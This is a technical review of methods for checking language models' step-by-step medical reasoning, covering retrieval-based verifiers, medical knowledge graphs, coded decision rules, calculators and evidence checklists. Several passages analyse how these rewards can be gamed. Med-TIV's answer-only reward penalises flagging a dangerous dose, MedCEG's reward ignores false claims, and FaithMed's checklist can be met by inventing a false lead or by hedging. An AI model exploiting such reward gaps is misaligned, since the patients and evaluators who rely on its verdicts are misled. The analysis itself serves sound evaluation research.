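The 20,000 whole-chain labels in each round of Med-TIV's training almost certainly record whether the chain reached the option in the answer key, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as "human-annotated". The labels come from Med-PRM's training data, and the Med-PRM paper describes no human annotation on that scale. Its experts marked 180 steps, from chains for six questions, and its label for a whole chain is a rule-based score that depends only on the final answer.

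Med-TIV is prompted to judge whether a chain contains any errors, but its reward depends on whether its verdict matches the correctness of the final answer. If a chain reaches the right answer but recommends a dangerous dose, Med-TIV receives a reward of 0 for looking up the dose and rejecting the chain, and 1 for missing the error and accepting it. Training therefore discourages it from reporting errors that retrieval was supposed to catch. This problem cannot be detected from the benchmark results, which are also based only on final answers.

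### PULSE: deciding when to look something up

Searching at every step takes time and can bring in distracting text. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, try to predict which steps need it. Their method, PULSE, uses the internal states of the model that writes the chain. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, a vector. For each step, PULSE averages the vectors of its tokens at layer *l* to get *h*ₗ, then measures how this average changes from one layer to the next:

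turn at layer *l* = angle(*h*ₗ, *h*ₗ₊₁) / angle(*h*_first, *h*_last)

shift at layer *l* = |*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ| / |*h*_last − *h*_first|

If the average moves steadily in a straight line, the shifts add up to 1. The more it wanders, the larger their sum. Zhao and colleagues found that the average wanders more in steps with factual errors, even among steps of similar length and layout. They trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether a step contains an error. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system searches for a passage using the step's main words, and the model rewrites the step using that passage.

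The step labels used to train the network came from a GPT model, which was given the correct answers and labelled 26% of 4,348 steps as errors. Unlike Med-PRM's judge, it was instructed not to fail a step merely for disagreeing with the correct answer. Two graduate students divided up the checking and looked up individual claims in reference works. They reviewed every chain with a wrong final answer and a sample of 100 questions with correct final answers. In that sample, they found more than 95% of the labels accurate. They did not label the same steps independently, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed.

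Zhao and colleagues' labels also differ from those of Med-PRM's experts when a step relies on an earlier error. Suppose a chain wrongly states that a patient's kidneys are healthy and then infers that the usual dose is safe. Zhao and colleagues fail only the false statement, because the inference would be valid if the kidneys were healthy. Med-PRM's experts had to fail both. A doctor can use the narrower labels to find where the chain first went wrong and the broader ones to see everything that depends on the mistake.

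On held-out MedMCQA questions, PULSE flagged 86% of the wrong steps written by Qwen2.5-7B, but about half of the steps it flagged were sound. A false alarm in PULSE usually leads only to an unnecessary search, though an irrelevant passage can still mislead the model. This many false alarms would be a serious weakness in a verifier that rejects the steps it flags.

In the main experiments, PULSE raised the same model's accuracy on MedMCQA from 57.0% to 81.7%. It searched a collection of facts that GPT-5.1 had written after seeing the test questions, their correct answers and the model's own chains. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that gave away an answer, but a hospital would have no collection so closely fitted to its cases. The collection does allow a fair test of when to search. On cases from the journal *JAMA*, PULSE reached 58.8% with three searches per question, compared with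 55.3% for searches at random steps and 53.9% for a search at every step.

### When retrieved text is poor evidence

Zhao and colleagues also tested public collections, with much weaker results:

| | *JAMA* cases, textbooks: accuracy | Searches per question | MedQA, StatPearls: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 51.4% | 0 | 61.7% | 0 |
| Search at every step | 45.4% | 3.9 | 61.3% | 5.6 |
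| PULSE | 47.6% | 2.3 | 63.5% | 1.0 |

On the *JAMA* cases, retrieval made the model worse. Zhao and colleagues blame textbooks that lacked the detailed facts these cases require, and passages on related subjects that distracted the model. On MedQA, PULSE gained 1.8 points, or 11 questions out of 600, which could be chance. The MedQA test also used a better search program and a filter for irrelevant passages, so the change of collection may not be the only reason the results differed.

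These figures are for models that answer questions, and irrelevant text may affect a verifier more or less. A verifier also needs a way to handle searches that find nothing useful. The lack of a relevant passage does not make a step false, but Med-PRM's two label values cannot record that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the step. This problem is most likely to affect steps about rare diseases and new treatments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may lack material on both, as well as region-specific guidelines.

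Guidelines can also disagree or go out of date. American cardiology guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, while European ones use 140/90. Only the American guidelines support a step that calls 135/85 high, so the verdict may depend on which passage the search program ranks first. Med-PRM's search ranks passages by relevance, and Yun and colleagues mention no preference for newer guidelines or for those of the patient's country. Zhao and colleagues warn about outdated passages, but their experiments do not measure the harm these passages cause.

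Even a correct and current guideline passage may not apply to the patient. Guidelines commonly recommend metformin for type 2 diabetes, but it is unsafe for someone with severe kidney failure. A verifier that matches the step "start metformin" to the general recommendation would mark the step as supported. To find the mistake, the verifier has to connect the recommendation with a kidney test result elsewhere in the notes and look up the exception.

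A retrieved passage can also be relevant to the disease but not to the current step. In one *JAMA* case, an eight-year-old girl has unusual membranes on both retinas, a sign of the genetic disorder neurofibromatosis type 2. The right next step is to take a family history and do genetic testing. PULSE searched at step 2 and found a passage linking such membranes to the disorder, and the model chose correctly. A rival trigger searched at step 1 and found a passage about early surgery. A second search returned more about surgery, and the model recommended an operation before the diagnosis was confirmed. Zhao and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their method, so it does not show how common the problem is.

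Finally, a judge may ignore the retrieved documents and still give a good verdict by relying on memory or, in Med-PRM's labelling, on the answer key. Researchers could test for this directly by replacing the relevant passage with one that contradicts it and checking whether the verdict changes. Yun and colleagues compared verifiers trained with and without retrieval, which shows an average benefit but not whether any particular score depends on the text.

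Med-TIV's reward does not directly encourage the verifier to read the evidence it retrieves, because a correct verdict from memory receives the same reward. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards the use of evidence directly, but it trains a model to answer questions, not to verify steps. It rewards each step according to clinician-written criteria for how well the step appraises and applies retrieved evidence. Across seven medical benchmarks, the trained model did 5.8% better than one rewarded only for final answers. It also scored 15.5% higher on the criteria than untrained models with the same ability to search, which is expected because it was trained on those criteria.

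## Medical knowledge graphs as a source of checkable reasoning paths

A knowledge graph stores facts in a form that a program can look up without interpreting prose, whereas a verifier that retrieves a passage must work out whether it is relevant to the step. The graph consists of entities (nodes), such as diseases, drugs and symptoms, joined by typed relations (edges). Each fact is a triplet, for example (lisinopril, indication, hypertension), which means that lisinopril is a standard treatment for high blood pressure. A series of edges leading from one node to another is a path. If a reasoning step corresponds to an edge or a short path, a program can find that edge or path in the graph.

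### What PrimeKG contains

Several medical systems use a graph called PrimeKG. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, describe how they assembled it from 20 sources, including DrugBank, the Human Phenotype Ontology and Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. They downloaded the sources between March and June 2021 and published instructions for updating the graph. It has 129,375 nodes of ten types, including 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs, and about 4.05 million edges of 30 types. A few of the relation types show where the edges are concentrated:

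| Relation | Edges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gene or protein present in a body part | 1,518,203 | 37.5% |
| Drug interacts with drug | 1,336,314 | 33.0% |
| Disease has a symptom or sign | 150,317 | 3.7% |
| Drug contraindicated in disease | 30,675 | 0.8% |
| Drug indicated for disease | 9,388 | 0.2% |
| Drug used off-label for disease | 2,568 | 0.1% |
| Disease lacks a symptom or sign | 1,193 | under 0.1% |

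The last five rows, which are closest to what a doctor reasons with, make up less than 5% of the graph. Most of the rest is molecular biology and drug interactions, so a path between a symptom and a diagnosis can easily pass through genes.

### MedReason: writing chains from graph paths

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, used PrimeKG to produce reasoning chains for training other models. They started from questions with known answers and gave the language tasks to GPT-4o:

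1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in the question and in the correct answer.
2. A program matches each entity to a node. It takes a node with exactly the same name if there is one. Otherwise it compares embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) and takes the most similar node if the similarity exceeds 0.85. Failing that, GPT-4o picks from a list of candidates or rejects them all.
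3. The program finds the shortest paths between each question entity and each answer entity, and GPT-4o keeps up to three per pair.
4. GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and the paths, and writes a chain as if it had worked out the answer itself.
5. GPT-4o answers the question again using the chain. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the chain.

One question describes a patient with difficulty walking, a broad-based gait and swelling of both optic discs. The first two findings match nodes in the graph exactly, and the third maps to the broader node "Abnormality of the optic disc". The search finds a path from difficulty walking through ataxia (poor coordination) to the answer, a brain tumour called medulloblastoma.

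The process began with 55,071 questions, produced reasoning chains for 45,725 of them and kept 32,682, at a cost of about $3,600. The final filter removed 6% of the chains for MedQA but 49% of those for PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

Training on these chains raised Llama 3.1 8B's average of eight test scores from 45.8% to 51.2%. Training on HuatuoGPT-o1's chains, which GPT-4o wrote without a graph, raised the average to only 49.9% but gave a higher score on MedQA (70.2% against 68.4%). The two datasets differ in questions and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graph. In their ablation, Wu and colleagues removed the answer filter, which lowered the score by 1.1 points, but they did not remove the paths.

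The graph also constrains the chains less than the method suggests. The writing prompt tells GPT-4o to ignore the paths and use its own expertise if none seem relevant or correct. No later stage compares the written steps with the graph. The filter tests only the answer, and GPT-4o can pass it by copying the conclusion at the end of the chain.

Wu and colleagues label a reasoning chain from their trained model, MedReason-8B, as accurate even though it contains several errors. The case is a woman with diabetes who feels full early and vomits food she ate hours before, which suggests that her stomach empties too slowly. The task is to choose a drug to add, and the model gives the correct answer, dapagliflozin. But its chain attributes the vomiting to high blood sugar, and it classifies dapagliflozin as a DPP-4 inhibitor (it is an SGLT2 inhibitor) and sitagliptin as a GLP-1 receptor agonist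 (it is a DPP-4 inhibitor). HuatuoGPT-o1 gives the wrong drug, but its chain identifies the stomach problem and classifies both drugs correctly. A lookup of drug classes would have caught both of MedReason-8B's classification errors.

Wu and colleagues also showed doctors from seven specialties pairs of chains from the two datasets, with more than 25 questions per specialty. Doctors in every specialty preferred MedReason's chains. They chose the better explanation in each pair but did not grade the individual steps.

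### MedCEG: a separate graph for each case

PrimeKG holds general facts and has no nodes for a particular patient's test results. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead built a graph of the reasoning for each of about 10,000 cases. They chose questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in fewer than half of 16 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a rationale for each, with up to four tries at reaching the correct answer. Three other models extracted triplets from the rationale, and any triplet that at least two of them found went into an evidence graph.

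To get the smaller Critical Evidence Graph, a model picks the node closest in meaning to the correct answer. A program works backwards from that node, collecting every edge that leads towards it. It then removes shortcuts, such as a direct edge A → C when the graph also has A → B → C. Researchers can also use evidence graphs to plan deliberate errors, or build them from a model's own text to see which statements support which.

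In training, a model extracts triplets from each new chain, and a program compares them with the Critical Evidence Graph. The comparison has three parts:

R_node = average, over the reference nodes, of each one's highest similarity to any node in the chain

R_struct = reference triplets found in the chain / all reference triplets

R_chain = reference triplets in the largest connected group of those found / all reference triplets

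The program matches entities and relations by the similarity of their embeddings, so the wording need not be identical. It combines the scores as follows:

R_reason = 0.5 R_node + 0.3 R_struct + 0.2 R_chain

total reward = 0.3 R_reason + 0.6 R_answer + 0.1 R_format

R_answer and R_format are each 1 or 0. Suppose the reference graph for the scurvy patient has four triplets: gastric bypass contributes to vitamin C deficiency, a diet with little fruit also contributes to it, the deficiency causes scurvy, and bleeding gums suggest scurvy. A chain includes only the first and last triplets, so R_struct is 0.5. It mentions every entity except the diet, for which the nearest match has a similarity of 0.6, so R_node is 0.92. The two triplets share no node, so the largest connected group contains only one of them and R_chain is 0.25. R_reason is 0.66, and the total is 0.90 if the answer is correct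 and in the right format.

If the same chain also claimed that scurvy is contagious, it would still earn 0.90, because all three parts measure how much of the reference the chain covers and none penalizes false additions. A chain that covers the entire reference but gives the wrong diagnosis earns 0.40. The answer therefore counts for more than the reasoning, and attempts that all answer correctly differ only in their reasoning scores.

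Mu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on prose versions of the evidence graphs, then applied the reward. Accuracy, in percent:

| | MedQA | MedBullets | MedCase | DiagnosisArena | Plain average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.6 | 44.5 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 47.2 |
| After training on graph-based prose | 72.0 | 59.1 | 28.7 | 47.5 | 57.6 |
| After training with the reward | 75.4 | 63.6 | 31.6 | 50.2 | 60.7 |

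The reward stage added about 3 points, compared with about 10 for the prose. Some of those 3 points seem to come from the graph, because rewarding only the answer and format gained little over the middle row. Leaving out R_chain lowered scores by between 1.3 and 2 points, more than leaving out either of the other parts. Three language models also rated the reasoning in chains with correct answers, giving MedCEG 8.64 out of 10 and MedReason-8B 7.89.

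### Comparing a model's paths with the graph

Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, use a graph to find errors in reasoning that a model has already produced. They had GPT-5-mini answer 530 diagnosis questions from MedQA and write its reasoning as paths between entities. Their graph is iBKH, from which they mainly use 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. They build reference paths to the correct diagnosis much as MedReason does. A program then looks for three kinds of error:

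- A missing error is a concept in the reference paths that the model left out, provided that a path leads from it to the correct diagnosis and none leads to the model's wrong one.
- A relation error is a step between two entities with no path from the first to the second.
- A branch error is a step from an entity that can reach the correct diagnosis to one that cannot.

Only the relation test works without a known diagnosis. In one walkthrough, a developer saw that the model often left out fever and wrongly diagnosed infections. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt corrected all eight cases with this pattern and raised overall accuracy from 81.5% to 84.3%. Xiang and colleagues point out that the walkthroughs were not controlled studies. The six AI researchers they interviewed found the tool useful, but the interviews did not measure what share of errors it catches or how many false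 alarms it raises.

*MedCoG* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) checks facts while GPT-4o is still working on a question. If GPT-4o judges that the question depends heavily on specific facts, it writes hypotheses to test, and a program searches PrimeKG for the shortest paths between the entities in each hypothesis. GPT-4o then decides whether the paths are sufficient or another search is needed.

Using the graph on every question lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.4% on the full MedQA test and from 41% to 37% on 100 hard questions. When GPT-4o chose when to use the graph and when to consult similar past cases, accuracy reached 90.0% on the full test and 52% on the hard questions. The past cases contributed to these results, so they don't show the effect of the graph alone.

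### A valid edge and the wrong patient

As with the general recommendation of metformin, a correct edge can support a step that is wrong for a particular patient. Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, treats hypertension. Suppose the reasoning chain for a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant includes the step "start lisinopril for her hypertension". A program matches both terms, finds the indication edge and marks the step as supported. But ACE inhibitors can damage the fetus's kidneys, so doctors avoid them in pregnancy.

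A safer rule would require an indication edge between the drug and the condition, and no contraindication edge between the drug and anything else in the patient's notes. PrimeKG has more than three times as many contraindication edges as indication edges, and Chandak and colleagues present the contraindication edges as an advantage over earlier graphs. However, pregnancy is not a disease, so the matching program may find no node for it or may match it to a complication of pregnancy. In either case, the absence of a contraindication edge would not show that the drug is safe for a pregnant patient.

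The program also has to use the relation's type. One path in MedCoG's published example runs from the ureter through the kidney and a gene to the drug carvedilol, then to peripheral arterial disease. The path lists only the nodes, so it doesn't show whether carvedilol treats the disease or is unsafe for people who have it. Lisinopril is unsafe in pregnancy, but a path from pregnancy to lisinopril in this format would look like a reason to prescribe it.

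MedCoG partly addresses this with a sufficiency check that prompts GPT-4o to look for gaps, such as missing side effects, and to request another search. This could catch the lisinopril step, but only if GPT-4o flags a possible problem before that search. VeriLLMed focuses on diseases and symptoms, so prescriptions are mostly outside its scope.

### Missing edges and mistaken matches

PrimeKG includes 90.8% of the 9,348 rare diseases in Orphanet, but a disease can have a node and still lack the edge that a step needs. A missing edge seems to have distorted the check in VeriLLMed's fever example. The program counts fever as a missing error only if no path leads from fever to the model's wrong diagnosis. Many of those wrong diagnoses were infections, which commonly cause fever, so iBKH probably lacks some of the relevant edges. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or outdated relations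 may affect their results and suggest adding alternative paths and expert review.

Conversely, a path may exist but mean very little. Chandak and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of their graph, so some path joins any two nodes in PrimeKG. One MedCoG example asks why a man's right ureter had widened, and the answer is an aneurysm of a nearby artery. One of the paths links the ureter to peripheral arterial disease through the kidney, a gene and vehicle emissions. None of the paths printed for the first hypothesis, that the aneurysm was pressing on the ureter, mentions an aneurysm. On the 100 hard questions, Zhao and colleagues counted 23 cases in which adding graph paths turned a right answer into a wrong one. Letting GPT-4o choose its strategy reduced such errors to 10.

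*Cite What You Explore* (2026) describes a system that first applies fixed rules about support, duplication and evidence quality, then has a language model judge whether the evidence fits the clinical hypothesis. If the resulting evidence is too sparse or weak, the system predicts from the patient's record alone. This avoids treating a gap in the graph as evidence against a step, but it leaves the step unchecked.

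Entity matching can fail even when the right edge exists. Chandak and colleagues use autism to show how inconsistent disease names are. One vocabulary lists 192 subtypes, another 37 and a third 6, while clinical research has identified 3. The team merged 22,236 disease terms into 17,080 nodes to bring the graph closer to clinical usage. In the aneurysm case, MedCoG seems to have matched a blocked ureter to "ureteropelvic junction obstruction", a blockage where the ureter leaves the kidney. A blockage there would not explain a widened ureter further down.

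VeriLLMed requires a similarity of 0.9 for an automatic match because similar medical terms often mean different things. Terms below the threshold still go to a language model, which chooses from the nearest candidates. Xiang and colleagues propose letting users correct doubtful matches, but neither they nor Wu and colleagues report how often the matching is wrong.

### Associations read as causes

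PrimeKG's edges have no direction. An edge between a disease and a symptom records that they occur together. A path from walking difficulty through ataxia to a tumour runs from effect to cause, since the tumour causes the ataxia. A model that turns such a path into prose has to add the causal explanation itself, and MedReason's answer filter would accept a wrong explanation as long as it ended with the right diagnosis.

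Mu and colleagues address this by asking for directional relations, such as "causes" and "rules out", when models extract triplets. They call the edges leading to the conclusion causally connected, but the program follows every type of relation alike, so the graph is sensitive to wording. "Bleeding gums suggest scurvy" leads to the diagnosis and stays in, while "scurvy causes bleeding gums" leads away from it and may drop out. Removing shortcuts can also delete a real cause. Smoking promotes heart attacks both by narrowing the arteries and by making blood clot more easily. If the graph already had the route through narrowed arteries, the program would remove a direct edge from smoking to heart attack.

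### Graphs written by language models

PrimeKG's facts come mostly from curated databases and experiments, but MedCEG's come from Gemini's rationales. The vote among three models tests whether a triplet appears in the rationale, not whether it is true. If Gemini misstates a mechanism and still reaches the right answer, all three models can extract the error, and training will then reward it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed graph may reinforce incorrect reasoning.

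A language model compared 1,000 of Gemini's rationales with the papers that originally described the cases and found that they contained 82% of the key evidence on average. This measures how much evidence Gemini left out but doesn't measure errors in what it wrote.

The extraction prompt can also introduce facts that are not in the text. It instructs the models to fill logical gaps with clinically essential steps. In the prompt's example, if the text implies a diagnosis from a mass, the models must add that the patient had a biopsy. The vote does little to filter out such additions because all three models receive the same instruction. A chain that correctly omits a biopsy nobody performed would then lose part of its reward.

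## Clinical decision rules, formulas and checklists as step checks

When clinical work follows a written procedure, such as a decision tree, a scoring formula or a checklist, a verifier can compare a step with the procedure instead of searching a graph or a library for a matching fact. A program can follow a decision tree exactly, but a formula needs numbers that must first be found in the patient's notes, and most checklist items need judgement.

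### Risk of bias as a decision tree

Before researchers pool the results of several medical trials, they judge how much flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. Many use a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of such trials. According to *ROBoto2* (2025), which describes software for this work, reviewers answer three to seven "signalling questions" in each of five areas. A flowchart turns the answers into a risk level for each area, and these levels determine the overall risk.

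Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, turned decision rules of this kind into code and used them to train a model. For bias in how a trial assigned patients to groups, the program goes through four questions:

1. Does the paper report how the researchers randomised patients? If not, the risk is moderate.
2. Was the method really random? If not, the risk is high.
3. Could anyone have predicted the next assignment? If so, the risk is moderate.
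4. Do the groups probably differ in a way that suggests the randomisation failed? If so, the risk is high. If not, it is low.

One example is a trial of stem cell transplants for Crohn's disease. The answers to the tree's questions are that the paper reports how patients were assigned to groups, that a computer generated the sequence, that sealed opaque envelopes kept it unpredictable, and that the groups were similar at the start. The tree therefore rates the risk of bias as low. If the researchers had assigned patients by date of birth, the program would have stopped at question 2 and rated the risk as high.

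A trial with a predictable sequence and unbalanced groups gets a moderate rating because the program stops before question 4. A trial with only unbalanced groups gets a high rating. The rule looks wrong here, although the program applies it correctly.

During training, the model reads the trial report, names each question, answers it with a fixed label and then gives a risk level. Its reward is

R = Σ (*w*₁ × question match + *w*₂ × label match) + risk level match

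where the sum runs over the steps and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are preset weights. A model that goes through three questions in the right order but gets one label wrong earns full marks for the questions and two thirds for the labels. The explanation it writes before each label earns nothing, so it could be nonsense.

The code compares the model's labels with reference labels. For these, Cochrane reviewers supplied only the risk levels, and Llama 3.1 405B generated the answers to the questions from a prompt containing the paper and the correct risk level. When the risk level is low, the tree allows only one set of answers, so the step labels add no information beyond the risk level. When it is moderate or high, Llama had to infer which flaw was responsible. Two master's students checked 20 of Llama's chains and found 96.7% of the labels correct, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

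### What the coded check added

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the step rewards and tested it on three sets of trials. They report F1, which combines the share of trials at a given risk level that the model finds with the share of its calls for that level that are right. These figures average F1 over the risk levels, in percent:

| | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
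|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the risk level only | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Reward for the steps as well | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| Gain | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The paper's headline figure is the 6.5 points on CochraneForest. The gain of half a point on 906 examples could easily be chance.

The model did worse when a learned judge replaced the coded check. Its F1 on CochraneForest was 56.1% with the open model GPT-OSS scoring the steps and 53.4% with Med-PRM. Pronesti and colleagues write that both judges improved on rewarding the risk level alone, but in their own results, rewarding the risk level alone scored 70.2%. Med-PRM was trained on exam questions, so it may not transfer to this task.

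Rewarding the steps but not the risk level also barely helped, raising F1 from 31.6% for the untrained model to 35.3%. This is surprising, because a model that answered every question correctly would only have to follow the tree to get the right level. The model either did not learn the answers or did not learn to apply the tree.

With both rewards, the model's risk level agreed with its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best of three much larger models without this training.

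In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) coded the Cochrane rules to audit ten existing models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly chose whether to answer or skip a follow-up question, based on its earlier answers, in 98.88% of cases. But only 45.13% of its assessments were consistent from start to finish.

Most of that fall comes from multiplying the agreement rates for the five areas. The model's risk level matched the level that the rules derive from its own answers 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time, and these rates multiply to about 47%. The 58% is for departures from the planned treatment. With perfect agreement in that area, the product would have been 81%.

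Consistent answers can still be false, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether models relied on the right evidence. They used an older version of the tool, for which reviewers had quoted the sentences behind each judgement. Depending on the model, 32% to 48% of all answers had the right risk level but cited text that did not closely match the reviewers' quotation. Huang and colleagues call these blind guesses, which is slightly too strong because the term also covers answers that cited a different but equally good sentence.

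When the rule is known, there is little reason to have a model apply it. In *ROBoto2*, a model answers the signalling questions from retrieved passages, a user checks the answers, and code computes the risk of bias from them. The risk rating therefore cannot contradict the answers, and the user can concentrate on whether the answers are correct.

### Medical calculators, stage by stage

Clinical formulas are just as exact as decision trees, but their inputs are scattered through a patient's notes. MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of about a thousand such problems, covers 55 calculators from the website MDCalc and accepts most numerical answers within 5% of the correct one. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, argued that this hides serious errors. They divided each solution into four stages and counted it as correct only if all four passed:

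- **Formula:** a language model compares the formula with a reference library.
- **Extraction:** the same judge compares the values taken from the notes with the benchmark's annotations.
- **Calculation:** the judge checks the arithmetic without the reference answer, so that a wrong formula does not count against correct sums.
- **Answer:** the judge compares the result with the correct one, allowing for different units.

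One case concerns a 57-year-old man with a diabetic foot and very high blood sugar. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, so doctors correct the measured value. The question names the formula to use, Hillier's:

corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

With a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, the corrected sodium is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2. The model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, using the coefficient from an older correction formula without subtracting 100 from the glucose.

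| Stage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Wrong | Coefficient of 0.016 and no subtraction |
| Extraction | Right | Sodium 127, glucose 527 |
| Calculation | Right | 0.016 × 527 = 8.432, and the sum is correct |
| Answer | Wrong | 135.4, not 137.2 |

The original benchmark marked this answer correct because it accepts any sodium from 130.4, which is clearly low, to 144.1, which is normal.

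When Wang and colleagues graded every stage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They also tightened the tolerance for answers, so right answers reached by wrong reasoning do not account for the whole 19-point drop. An answer with two decimal places was supposed to be within 0.005 of the correct value, but their published instructions to the judge accept answers rounded to the nearest whole number. This makes it hard to tell how much the tolerance contributed.

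They tested the judge on 46 solutions that two medical experts and two students from related fields had also graded. Agreement, in percent:

| | Formula | Extraction | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| Judge with expert | 90.2 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 97.8 |
| Expert with student | 72.3 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 91.3 |

With 46 solutions, each disagreement between two people lowers their agreement by 2.2 percentage points, so the judge and the experts are nearly level except on extraction. The figures are not corrected for chance agreement. The graders were also not entirely independent of the judge, because their spreadsheet included its verdicts and their instructions said the final answer had already been checked. This probably explains some of the high agreement in the last column.

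Extraction needs the most interpretation, such as choosing between today's creatinine and yesterday's, or deciding whether "trace ascites" counts as fluid in the abdomen. Extraction errors are also the hardest to remove. Wang and colleagues' system, MedRaC, looks up the formula and has the model write Python code for the arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 8B, it cut formula errors from 757 to 170 and arithmetic errors from 426 to 74. Errors in extracting values fell only from 301 to 237, and misjudged clinical findings from 305 to 223. The remaining errors are therefore mostly in extracting values and judging clinical findings, where the judge is least reliable.

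Judge models can also differ on which stage failed first. Without the code component, DeepSeek-R1 identified calculation as the first stage to fail in 32% of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 did so in 7%. Running the calculations in a program would resolve most of these disagreements.

The reference rules need checking too. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty cases from the benchmark after clinicians reviewed it. Its version of the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, gave every woman a point that the real score gives only for pregnancy and certain related conditions. For some problems with negative answers, the benchmark swapped the upper and lower limits of the accepted range, so no answer could pass.

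Even a perfect four-stage check doesn't cover the choice of calculator, which comes first. The sodium question specified Hillier's equation, but a doctor has to decide which calculator, if any, suits the patient.

### FaithMed's checklist for evidence-based medicine

No formula covers a whole treatment decision, but evidence-based medicine describes good practice in five stages: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the decision. FaithMed, which rewards a model for its use of retrieved evidence, turns these stages into items that a judge model marks as met or unmet.

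Zhang and colleagues began with 26 items designed with clinicians. A language model scored 300 reasoning chains on all of them, and a program then applied three rules:

- merge two items if their scores have a correlation above 0.70 in either direction
- rewrite an item if it does not apply in more than 80% of cases
- remove an item if chains meet it more than 95% or less than 5% of the time

After three rounds, 15 items remained, three for each stage, and a medical expert made the final edits. The rules favour items that distinguish one chain from another, which is useful for training, but these aren't necessarily the most clinically important items. The rules would remove an item on drug allergies that 96% of chains met, although failing to meet it in the other 4% could be fatal to a patient.

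Each step is judged only on the items that fit it. The opening step gets the "ask" items, any search gets "acquire", any step that follows a successful search gets "appraise" and "apply", and the final answer gets "assess". In a chain with one search followed by an answer, the first step is therefore judged on six items and the second on nine.

The model makes eight attempts at each question. Training favours a step according to its advantage, which measures how much better it did than comparable alternatives:

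*A* = *A*_answer + 0.05 × *A*_checklist

*A*_answer subtracts the group average from the attempt's final-answer reward, as in Med-TIV's training, but then also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Every step in an attempt gets the same *A*_answer. *A*_checklist similarly compares a step's checklist score with the scores of other steps taken with similar evidence available. If four of the eight answers are right, *A*_answer is +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones. A step whose checklist score is two standard deviations above its peers' then gets 1.1 in a right attempt and −0.9 in a wrong one.

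The checklist therefore makes little difference when some of the eight answers are right and others are wrong. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, *A*_answer is zero and the checklist alone determines which steps training reinforces.

Zhang and colleagues compared rewards for two sizes of Qwen3, some of which had first learned to imitate chains from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent:

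| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Answer and whole-chain checklist | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Answer and step-level checklist | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

Without training the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains first, step-level rewards beat answer-only rewards by 6.8 and 4.7 points, which average to the reported 5.8. After imitation, the gains shrink to 1.1 and 2.1 points, which may be because the model has already learned some of what the checklist rewards.

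Whole-chain rewards, which give every step the entire chain's checklist score, helped little or hurt performance. Under these rewards, a poor first search can get credit for a careful appraisal two steps later. Matching each checklist item to the step it describes seems to matter more than having a checklist.

The gain is also uneven. For the 4B model, more than half of it comes from MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%. The smaller model improved on all seven benchmarks.

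### What a checklist can miss

A step can satisfy the checklist and still be wrong for the patient. Zhang and colleagues present, as a good example of applying evidence, a chain about a 12-year-old with leprosy who has four numb patches of skin. The chain cites one passage that puts fewer than six patches in the milder category and another that recommends rifampicin and dapsone for that category. It then rules out the options that add a third drug, clofazimine. It compares the evidence with the patient and supports its exclusions with citations, as the checklist requires. But since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both categories.

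The step would meet the same items even if the child had G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which dapsone can destroy red blood cells. None of the 15 items specifically covers contraindications, allergies or the age of a guideline. One can be met by naming a trade-off, such as benefit against harm, but any relevant trade-off counts.

A chain can satisfy other items largely through its wording. To pass the item on premature conclusions, it has to state an initial hypothesis, cite a clue against it and revise it. A chain that invents a false lead and then drops it can therefore pass, even if one that goes straight to the correct diagnosis fails. Similarly, a sentence admitting that the evidence is limited can earn credit for calibrated uncertainty. A judge model may reward that sentence without working out whether the doubt was justified.

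The item on faithful use of evidence is much harder to fake. A step fails if even one cited claim does not match its passage, including in the direction of any cause and effect.

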